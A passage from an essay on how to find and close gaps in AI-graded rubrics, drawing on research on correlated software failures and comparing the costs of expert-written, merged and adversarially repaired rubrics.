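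The same thing can happen when several models draft a rubric from one prompt and one set of extracts. Developers can easily fix the part of a shared gap that comes from the prompt and extracts by varying the prompts and giving at least one model the full documents. The stronger models in Gun's check may also have missed some limits, so the true share could be higher than one in eight.

### What software engineers learned from independent programs

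Engineers have long hoped that several independently written programs would be safer than one. If three teams write the same program separately, a majority vote should override any mistake that only one team makes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more.

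The programs were reliable individually, with an average failure rate of about 0.07%. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than we would expect if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the multi-version method, and other critics objected that the programmers were students and that the development process was not rigorous enough. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether versions fail independently, and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. Although shared failures reduced the benefit of extra versions, Les Hatton argued from their data in 1997 that a vote among three versions was still much more reliable than a single typical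 version.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. Two versions written separately then both fail with probability

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the joint failure rate we would see if failures were independent. The second is greater than zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, so working separately isn't enough to make joint failures that rare. This is the difficulty effect that Jo and colleagues describe, applied to people.

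In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the analysis to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the resulting programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The same reasoning favours combining a model with an expert over combining two models. A pharmacist who talks to customers every day and a model that learned from text may find different requirements obvious.

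### Why another model can't replace missing data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer with a single dataset can train several models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why they fail. Some failures come from random choices during training, and retraining with new random choices can fix these. Under certain conditions, the chance that every model fails then falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

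Other failures occur because the dataset contains nothing about a certain kind of case. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and the developer draws 1,000 cases at random. The chance that the dataset contains none of the rare kind is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 cases, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. If the dataset contains none, all the models may fail on that kind of case, however many the developer trains. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the extra data needed grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the acceptable chance that every model fails.

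The proof concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, while language models train on far more text, which isn't randomly sampled. The distinction still applies to rubrics. Another draft can recover a requirement that a model learned in training but happened to leave out. If the models' training text never covered the requirement, the rubric writer needs another source.

### Borrowing from experts' earlier rubrics

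Rubrics that experts have already written for similar questions may supply some of the missing knowledge. Dhole and Agichtein's RubricRAG method finds the 20 most similar medical questions in a collection and shows the drafting model their physician-written rubrics. With a similarity threshold of 0.2, the share of the physicians' criteria that Qwen3-14B missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the share of its own criteria that matched nothing in the physicians' rubric fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. However, the drafts became more repetitive, with the share of overlapping criterion pairs rising from 12.6% to 17.0%.

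It is unclear how much medical knowledge the examples supplied. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for random questions raised *F*<sub>1</sub> from 0.521 to 0.548, and showing it rubrics for similar questions raised it to 0.567. So more than half of the improvement came from seeing any physicians' rubrics, perhaps because they showed the model how specific to be. Similarity mattered more for the correlation with physicians' scores, where random examples gave only about a third of the improvement.

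For the woman in labour at a rural health post, the new draft has 12 criteria and puts more emphasis on arranging transport and monitoring the mother and baby. It still omits the two emergency steps missing from the first draft. The program can take a requirement from earlier rubrics only if an expert has already written it down for a question similar enough for the program to find.

### Documents and recorded outcomes

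Guidelines, laws and databases can supply such facts when the drafting model does not. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues call criteria based on these sources "knowledge-grounded". An obstetric emergency manual, for example, would probably contain both steps missing from the labour rubric.

The way a system searches can recreate the gap, though. If a model writes the search query, it will look for topics it has already thought of. A search for the paracetamol dose for a 50 kg adult may return only a dosing table and miss the warning about cold remedies elsewhere in the same guidance. In Gun's study, the software selected a median of 12% of each document's text for the models to read. When the relevant guideline is short, it is safer to give the model all of it.

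Records of past failures can reveal requirements that nobody thought to write into a guideline. In 2005, Anne Larson and colleagues reported on 275 US patients with acute liver failure caused by paracetamol. Nearly half had overdosed by accident, and 38% of those patients had taken two or more products containing the drug at the same time. Anyone who read those cases while writing the paracetamol rubric would probably add the missing warning. A law firm could similarly review disputes that followed earlier deals to find what the due-diligence memos should have mentioned.

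The rubric writer can take a bad outcome from such records, work out what information could have prevented it, and turn that into a criterion. An expert should check the criterion, because a single unusual case can suggest a requirement that most users don't need. The method also depends on someone having recorded the harm and identified its cause. Larson's study has been public for two decades, so models have probably learned its findings. Recent or unpublished records, such as a hospital's incident reports, are more likely to add knowledge that every model lacks.

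### Experts from other places

Knowledge also varies by region. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 questions about features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the questions (5.7%). A rubric about one of these systems could contain a false requirement that every model would approve, while someone who reads the script might notice the error immediately.

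An expert from a second country could also improve the paracetamol rubric. Tablets containing 650 mg are common in India, and eight of them contain 5.2 g, well over the daily limit. An Indian pharmacist might therefore require any answer that counts tablets to state their strength. Models may know about 650 mg tablets, but someone who sells them every day is more likely to think of them. Experts from another institution can help in the same way. A nurse at a poison centre, for example, hears about mistakes that a hospital pharmacist may never see.

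None of these studies measures how many valid criteria an expert from another region or institution adds, compared with a second expert from the same one. Local rules can also conflict, so the person merging the lists has to decide which users the rubric is for.

Independent experts may still share the models' gaps, because they learned from many of the same textbooks, guidelines and papers. Spiro found a hint of this in the forecasting data. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, people and models tended to overestimate probabilities on similar topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models' biases came from human writing. But the comparison covered only five topics, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed later, though there were only 60 of those.

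If experts share the models' gaps, hiring another specialist with the same training will help less than the 6% in the earlier calculation suggests. Someone with different practical experience is a better choice, even if they have fewer formal qualifications.

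## Is the extra expert time worth the coverage it buys?

An independent expert may add requirements that every model misses, but an expert's rubric can cost over a thousand times as much as a model's. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs. It also found that a model's rubrics eventually ranked medical notes much as a second clinician's did, which is a serious argument for leaving the experts out.

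### Clinicians at $29.50 a rubric, a model at two cents

The study tested Hyperscribe, a system from the health-software company Canvas Medical that turns a recorded consultation into updates to the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. Two clinicians worked separately on each case. Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five Hyperscribe notes, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote weighted criteria. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score over three grading runs was higher than the worst note's highest.

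The clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes per rubric. At an assumed $100 an hour, each rubric would cost about $29.50. OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric for each of the 823 cases at a total cost of about $14, or $0.02 per rubric.

Seven versions of Hyperscribe then wrote ten notes per case, and Shah and colleagues checked whether different rubrics put those notes in the same order. Their measure was Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of notes that two rubrics rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The table gives the range of median values:

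| Hyperscribe versions | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the last three versions, replacing the second clinician with the model did not reduce measured agreement. A developer can get nearly 1,500 rubrics from o3 for the price of one from a clinician, and newer models have since overtaken o3. The clinicians also agreed only moderately with each other, so part of what a second expert adds may be personal preference. Money saved on rubrics can also pay for questions about many more situations, which will catch failures that even a perfect rubric for one situation would miss.

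### What similar rankings can hide

The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the later notes were so good. Median scores rose from about 84% with the first four versions to about 95% with the last three, and at least a quarter of the later scores were 100%. When most notes score nearly the same, their order depends on small differences, so any two rubrics will tend to agree less. Averaged over the versions, agreement between clinicians fell from 0.53 to 0.41, while agreement between clinicians and the model rose from 0.38 to 0.44. About two thirds of the change in the gap between these two measures therefore came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. On the earlier notes, which differed more in quality, the model clearly agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with each other.

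Shah and colleagues attribute the smaller part, the model's rise, to better model-written rubrics. But they describe only one set of 823 such rubrics, so the notes are probably what changed between versions.

Two rubrics can also rank notes similarly while using different criteria, as Shah and colleagues point out. Every rubric in the study had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the existing record. The median clinician's rubric had five criteria, so about two in five addressed the same topics by design. Shah and colleagues didn't match the remaining criteria by meaning, so the study has no coverage figure. As with other score correlations, a clinician's criterion that all ten notes failed wouldn't change the ranking.

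The clinicians were also not fully independent. They had read several AI-written notes before writing anything, and they could start from a rubric the software had filled in from the case. Both would tend to make their criteria more like a model's.

The task also suited the model, because these rubrics judge whether a note records what people said, and the transcript contains most of that. A rubric for the paracetamol question, by contrast, has to include a risk that the question never mentions.

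The clinicians' rubrics may still have been no better than o3's. Agreement between rankings can't show whether they were better, because it doesn't measure what each clinician added.

### A way to decide

The expected value of an expert's independent draft for one question is roughly

$$V = n\,p\,h - c$$

where *n* is the number of valid criteria that the draft adds to the model's, *p* is the chance that each one matters, *h* is the harm avoided when it does, and *c* is the cost of writing the draft and reconciling the two lists. A criterion matters if the trained model would otherwise leave the point out and somebody would be worse off.

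For the paracetamol question, the expert adds one criterion, the warning about cold remedies. Writing the list costs $29.50, and ten minutes of reconciling at the same hourly rate brings the total cost, *c*, to about $46. If the warning has a 10% chance of mattering, the draft is worth buying when the harm avoided, *h*, is worth more than $460. A case of liver failure costs far more than that. For a question about how to word a thank-you note, *h* is close to zero, so an expert draft isn't worth buying however many criteria it adds.

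Now suppose a developer has 10,000 health questions. At Shah and colleagues' prices, and before any reconciling, the options are:

| Drafts | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0 | about $200 |
| Experts for a random 5% (500 questions) | 148 | about $14,750 |
| Experts for all 10,000 | 2,950 | about $295,000 |

Reconciling would add about $8,300 for the 500 questions in the 5% sample and $167,000 for the full set. Shah and colleagues recommend mixing clinicians' rubrics with models' and treating the proportion as adjustable. They leave the best proportion to later research, but the 5% sample is a cheap way to find it.

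### Auditing 500 questions

The audit has four steps:

1. A model drafts rubrics for all 10,000 questions, and the developer picks 500 questions at random.
2. For each of the 500, an expert writes and locks a list of criteria without seeing the draft or any model's answer.
3. A second expert compares the lists and looks at each valid criterion that only the first expert had. It counts as important if an answer without it could harm or seriously mislead the user.
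4. The developer counts the questions whose draft lacks at least one important criterion.

Suppose 60 of the 500 drafts have such a gap. The omission rate is then 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%, so somewhere between 900 and 1,500 of the 10,000 drafts need an addition. Splitting the result by topic is more useful. These numbers are invented, and the last column includes reconciling:

| Topic | Questions | Sampled | Drafts with an important gap | Expert cost per gap found |
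|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 2,000 | 100 | 36 | $130 |
| Symptoms and tests | 3,000 | 150 | 15 | $460 |
| Sleep, diet and exercise | 5,000 | 250 | 9 | $1,280 |

The last column shows how much closing one important gap must be worth for expert drafts to break even. That is about $130 for the remaining medicine questions and about ten times as much for sleep and diet. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals are far apart, at 27–46% for medicine and 2–7% for sleep and diet.

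If the developer stops at medicines, experts draft the other 1,900 questions for about $88,000. Including the sample, the total is $111,000, or 24% of the $462,000 it would cost to cover all 10,000 questions. This would close about 62% of the important gaps.

Sometimes the sample makes further expert drafts unnecessary. If 20 of the 36 medicine gaps are failures to mention other products with the same ingredient, the developer can add that instruction to the drafting prompt and redraft all 2,000 medicine rubrics for about $40. The developer should then check the result on a small fresh sample, because the first sample shaped the new prompt.

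The audit counts only the omissions that the experts thought of, so the true omission rate is probably higher. Giving 100 of the 500 questions to another expert with a different background would cost about $2,950 and show how much one expert leaves out. Rare dangers are harder to find. Even if the audit found no important gaps, up to 0.6% of the drafts (about 60 in 10,000) could have one. A developer who worries about a particular danger, such as overdoses, should sample those questions more heavily and weight the results accordingly.

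### What expert rubrics cost elsewhere

The prices so far depend on a $100 hourly rate and short rubrics. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October. At that rate, a 17.7-minute rubric costs $118, the 5% sample costs $59,000 and the full set costs $1.18 million.

Even Shah and colleagues' figure depends on which rubrics are counted. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, about half passed the test on the best and worst notes, and the study used 1,646. Dividing by the rubrics used gives 33 minutes and $56 per rubric. But the hours included time spent comparing notes and checking scores, which an expert writing an independent list wouldn't need to do.

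*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what its experts were paid. Three legal experts separately wrote a reference answer and a rubric for each Chinese legal question, and the researchers then consolidated the drafts. Each expert received between $44.10 and $73.50 per question. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question. Only 649 questions passed quality control, so each one kept cost about $237.

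Tasks with longer answers take experts much more time. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had people with professional experience in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write tasks that call for a multi-page report. One person spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing the question, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three answers. The researchers banned language models throughout. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Sharma and colleagues needed over 2,800 hours for their 101 research questions, or about 28 hours per question.

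*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) involved 502 current and former investment bankers and 100 tasks, with an average of 150 criteria per task. At the clinicians' pace of five criteria in 17.7 minutes, one such rubric would take nearly nine hours. Bankers also had to pass an assessment and complete training in rubric writing before they could create tasks. *Xpertbench* required its experts to take an exam and complete a trial task, and an hourly rate leaves out the cost of this kind of recruiting and testing.

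If an independent draft takes ten hours instead of 18 minutes, auditing the 5% sample of 500 questions costs $500,000 at $100 an hour, which is probably more than anyone would pay. A sample of 30 would cost $30,000 and could still reveal a high omission rate, but it would be too small to compare topics.

### What the other two remedies cost

Adversarial repair needs no expert time but many model calls. In Yang and colleagues' procedure, a successful round on a rubric with five criteria takes at least 14 calls: one to attack, five to grade, one to judge, one to repair, five to grade again and one to review. If the rubric survives three attacks and the procedure then stops, the total is about 20 calls. Seven successful rounds take about 100.

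Yang and colleagues report the tokens and time that repair takes, but not its price in dollars. At two cents a call, the price of a whole rubric from o3, repairing 10,000 rubrics would cost $4,000 to $20,000. The real figure is probably lower, because most calls return only a pass or a fail. At worst, repair would cost about as much as the 5% expert sample, and the developer pays for it once, before training.

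Merging costs even less up front, about $600 for three drafts per question across the whole set. It adds expense later, because somebody has to grade with the longer rubric or shorten it.

In training, the grader marks every criterion for every answer. If the policy writes 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions, a rubric of 20.6 criteria (the average for one of *Rubricon*'s drafts) requires 3.3 million marks per pass through the questions. A merged rubric of 103.2 criteria requires 16.5 million. Wang and colleagues calculated what it costs to mark half of their 7,347 pairs of answers and criteria, with one criterion per call. The bill was $0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and $41.46 with Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was only slightly better. Scaled up, those prices give:

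| Grader | Single draft, one pass | Merged rubric, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $450 | $2,250 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $37,000 | $186,000 |

With the expensive grader, the extra criteria add $149,000 per pass, about half the cost of expert drafts for every question. These are 2025 prices for marking long reports, so marking short answers today would cost less. Marking many criteria in one call also saves money. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, spent $0.27 per report on grading, and the 12 reports its human annotators checked had about 300 criteria each.

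Having an expert shorten the merged rubric can cost more than having the same expert write a short one from scratch. At 15 seconds per criterion, reading 103 candidates takes 26 minutes and costs $43, while a clinician can write a short list in 17.7 minutes for $29.50. Reading the due-diligence pools described earlier, which have 336 to 478 candidates, would take 84 to 120 minutes. If three experts vote on every candidate, as in Gong and colleagues' procedure, the cost triples.

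Most of the time experts spend reading criteria leads to no changes. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight criteria. This is another reason to have a program group near-duplicate criteria before experts read them.

How experts give their views also affects how long they take. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts helped improve a codebook, a set of instructions for labelling texts. Editing it directly took them 53 minutes on average, answering questions about it took 179, and writing reasons for their labels took 169. These averages are rough because there were only two experts, and one edited for 26 minutes while the other edited for 81. Still, a developer who wants a written reason for every decision on a pool of 100 criteria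 should expect to need more expert time. Reasons are most useful for rejected criteria, because a later reviewer may want to reverse the decision.

### Which order to work in

Experts usually come last in the process. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted the rubrics, and six experts revised them in two rounds. The work still took about 150 hours. *Rubricon* predicts that expert review after the automatic stages will save a great deal of time over writing from scratch. That is probably true for correcting criteria, but this order is the worst one for finding omissions, because the expert starts from a long, polished list that has already passed several rounds of adversarial testing.

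In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics for the core areas of an audit, a model extended their structure to the remaining tasks, and certified accountants revised the results after trying them on several models' answers. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the whole benchmark, including the tasks and the correct answers. This method spreads one expert's priorities across many rubrics with little extra expert time, but it won't supply a requirement that applies to only one task the examples don't cover.

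For questions where a gap could do serious harm, such as the medicines group, the expert should always write first. The developer then merges the expert's locked list with drafts from several model families and attacks the combined rubric. The attacker doesn't waste rounds on gaps the expert has already closed, and the expert returns only to rule on criteria that only one source proposed and defects that the judging models dispute.

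Everything else can go through merging and repair without an expert, except the random 500. Experts still write their lists for those blind, but the comparison should wait until the automatic steps have finished. Comparing the lists with the first drafts would exaggerate the value of expert time, because it would count gaps that a few cents of model calls would fix. For example, if 60 of the 500 first drafts have an important gap and repair fixes 25 of them, 35 still have one, so decisions about further spending should use the remaining 7% rather than the original 12%.

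### Prices nobody has published

The clinicians' rubrics cost about $6 per criterion, and the Chinese legal ones about $12. Sharma and colleagues spent about 65 minutes per criterion, or $108 at $100 an hour, though their hours cover the whole benchmark. But a model would have written many of the same criteria for a fraction of a cent each, so the useful figure is the cost of each valid criterion that the cheaper method missed. If a $29.50 draft adds one such criterion, that criterion costs $29.50. If only one draft in five adds one, it costs about $148.

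No study appears to have published that figure for any of the three remedies. Calculating it for expert drafts and merging would require the missing controlled comparisons described in earlier sections. For adversarial repair, the count should include new requirements but not criteria that the repair only reworded. A developer who runs the 5% audit could calculate the figures for merging and repair by saving each rubric after every stage and matching every version against the same 500 expert lists.

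Some of the data may already exist. Chen and colleagues paid three legal experts an average of about $59 each per question for *LexRubric*, so matching the criteria in the experts' separate drafts would show what the second and third experts added. Shah and colleagues have two clinicians' rubrics and one model's rubric for each of 823 cases, along with the cost of each kind, and they plan to release the data. Matching those criteria by meaning would give a first estimate of what $29.50 buys, although the AI-written notes and pre-filled rubrics may have reduced the number of criteria unique to the clinicians.
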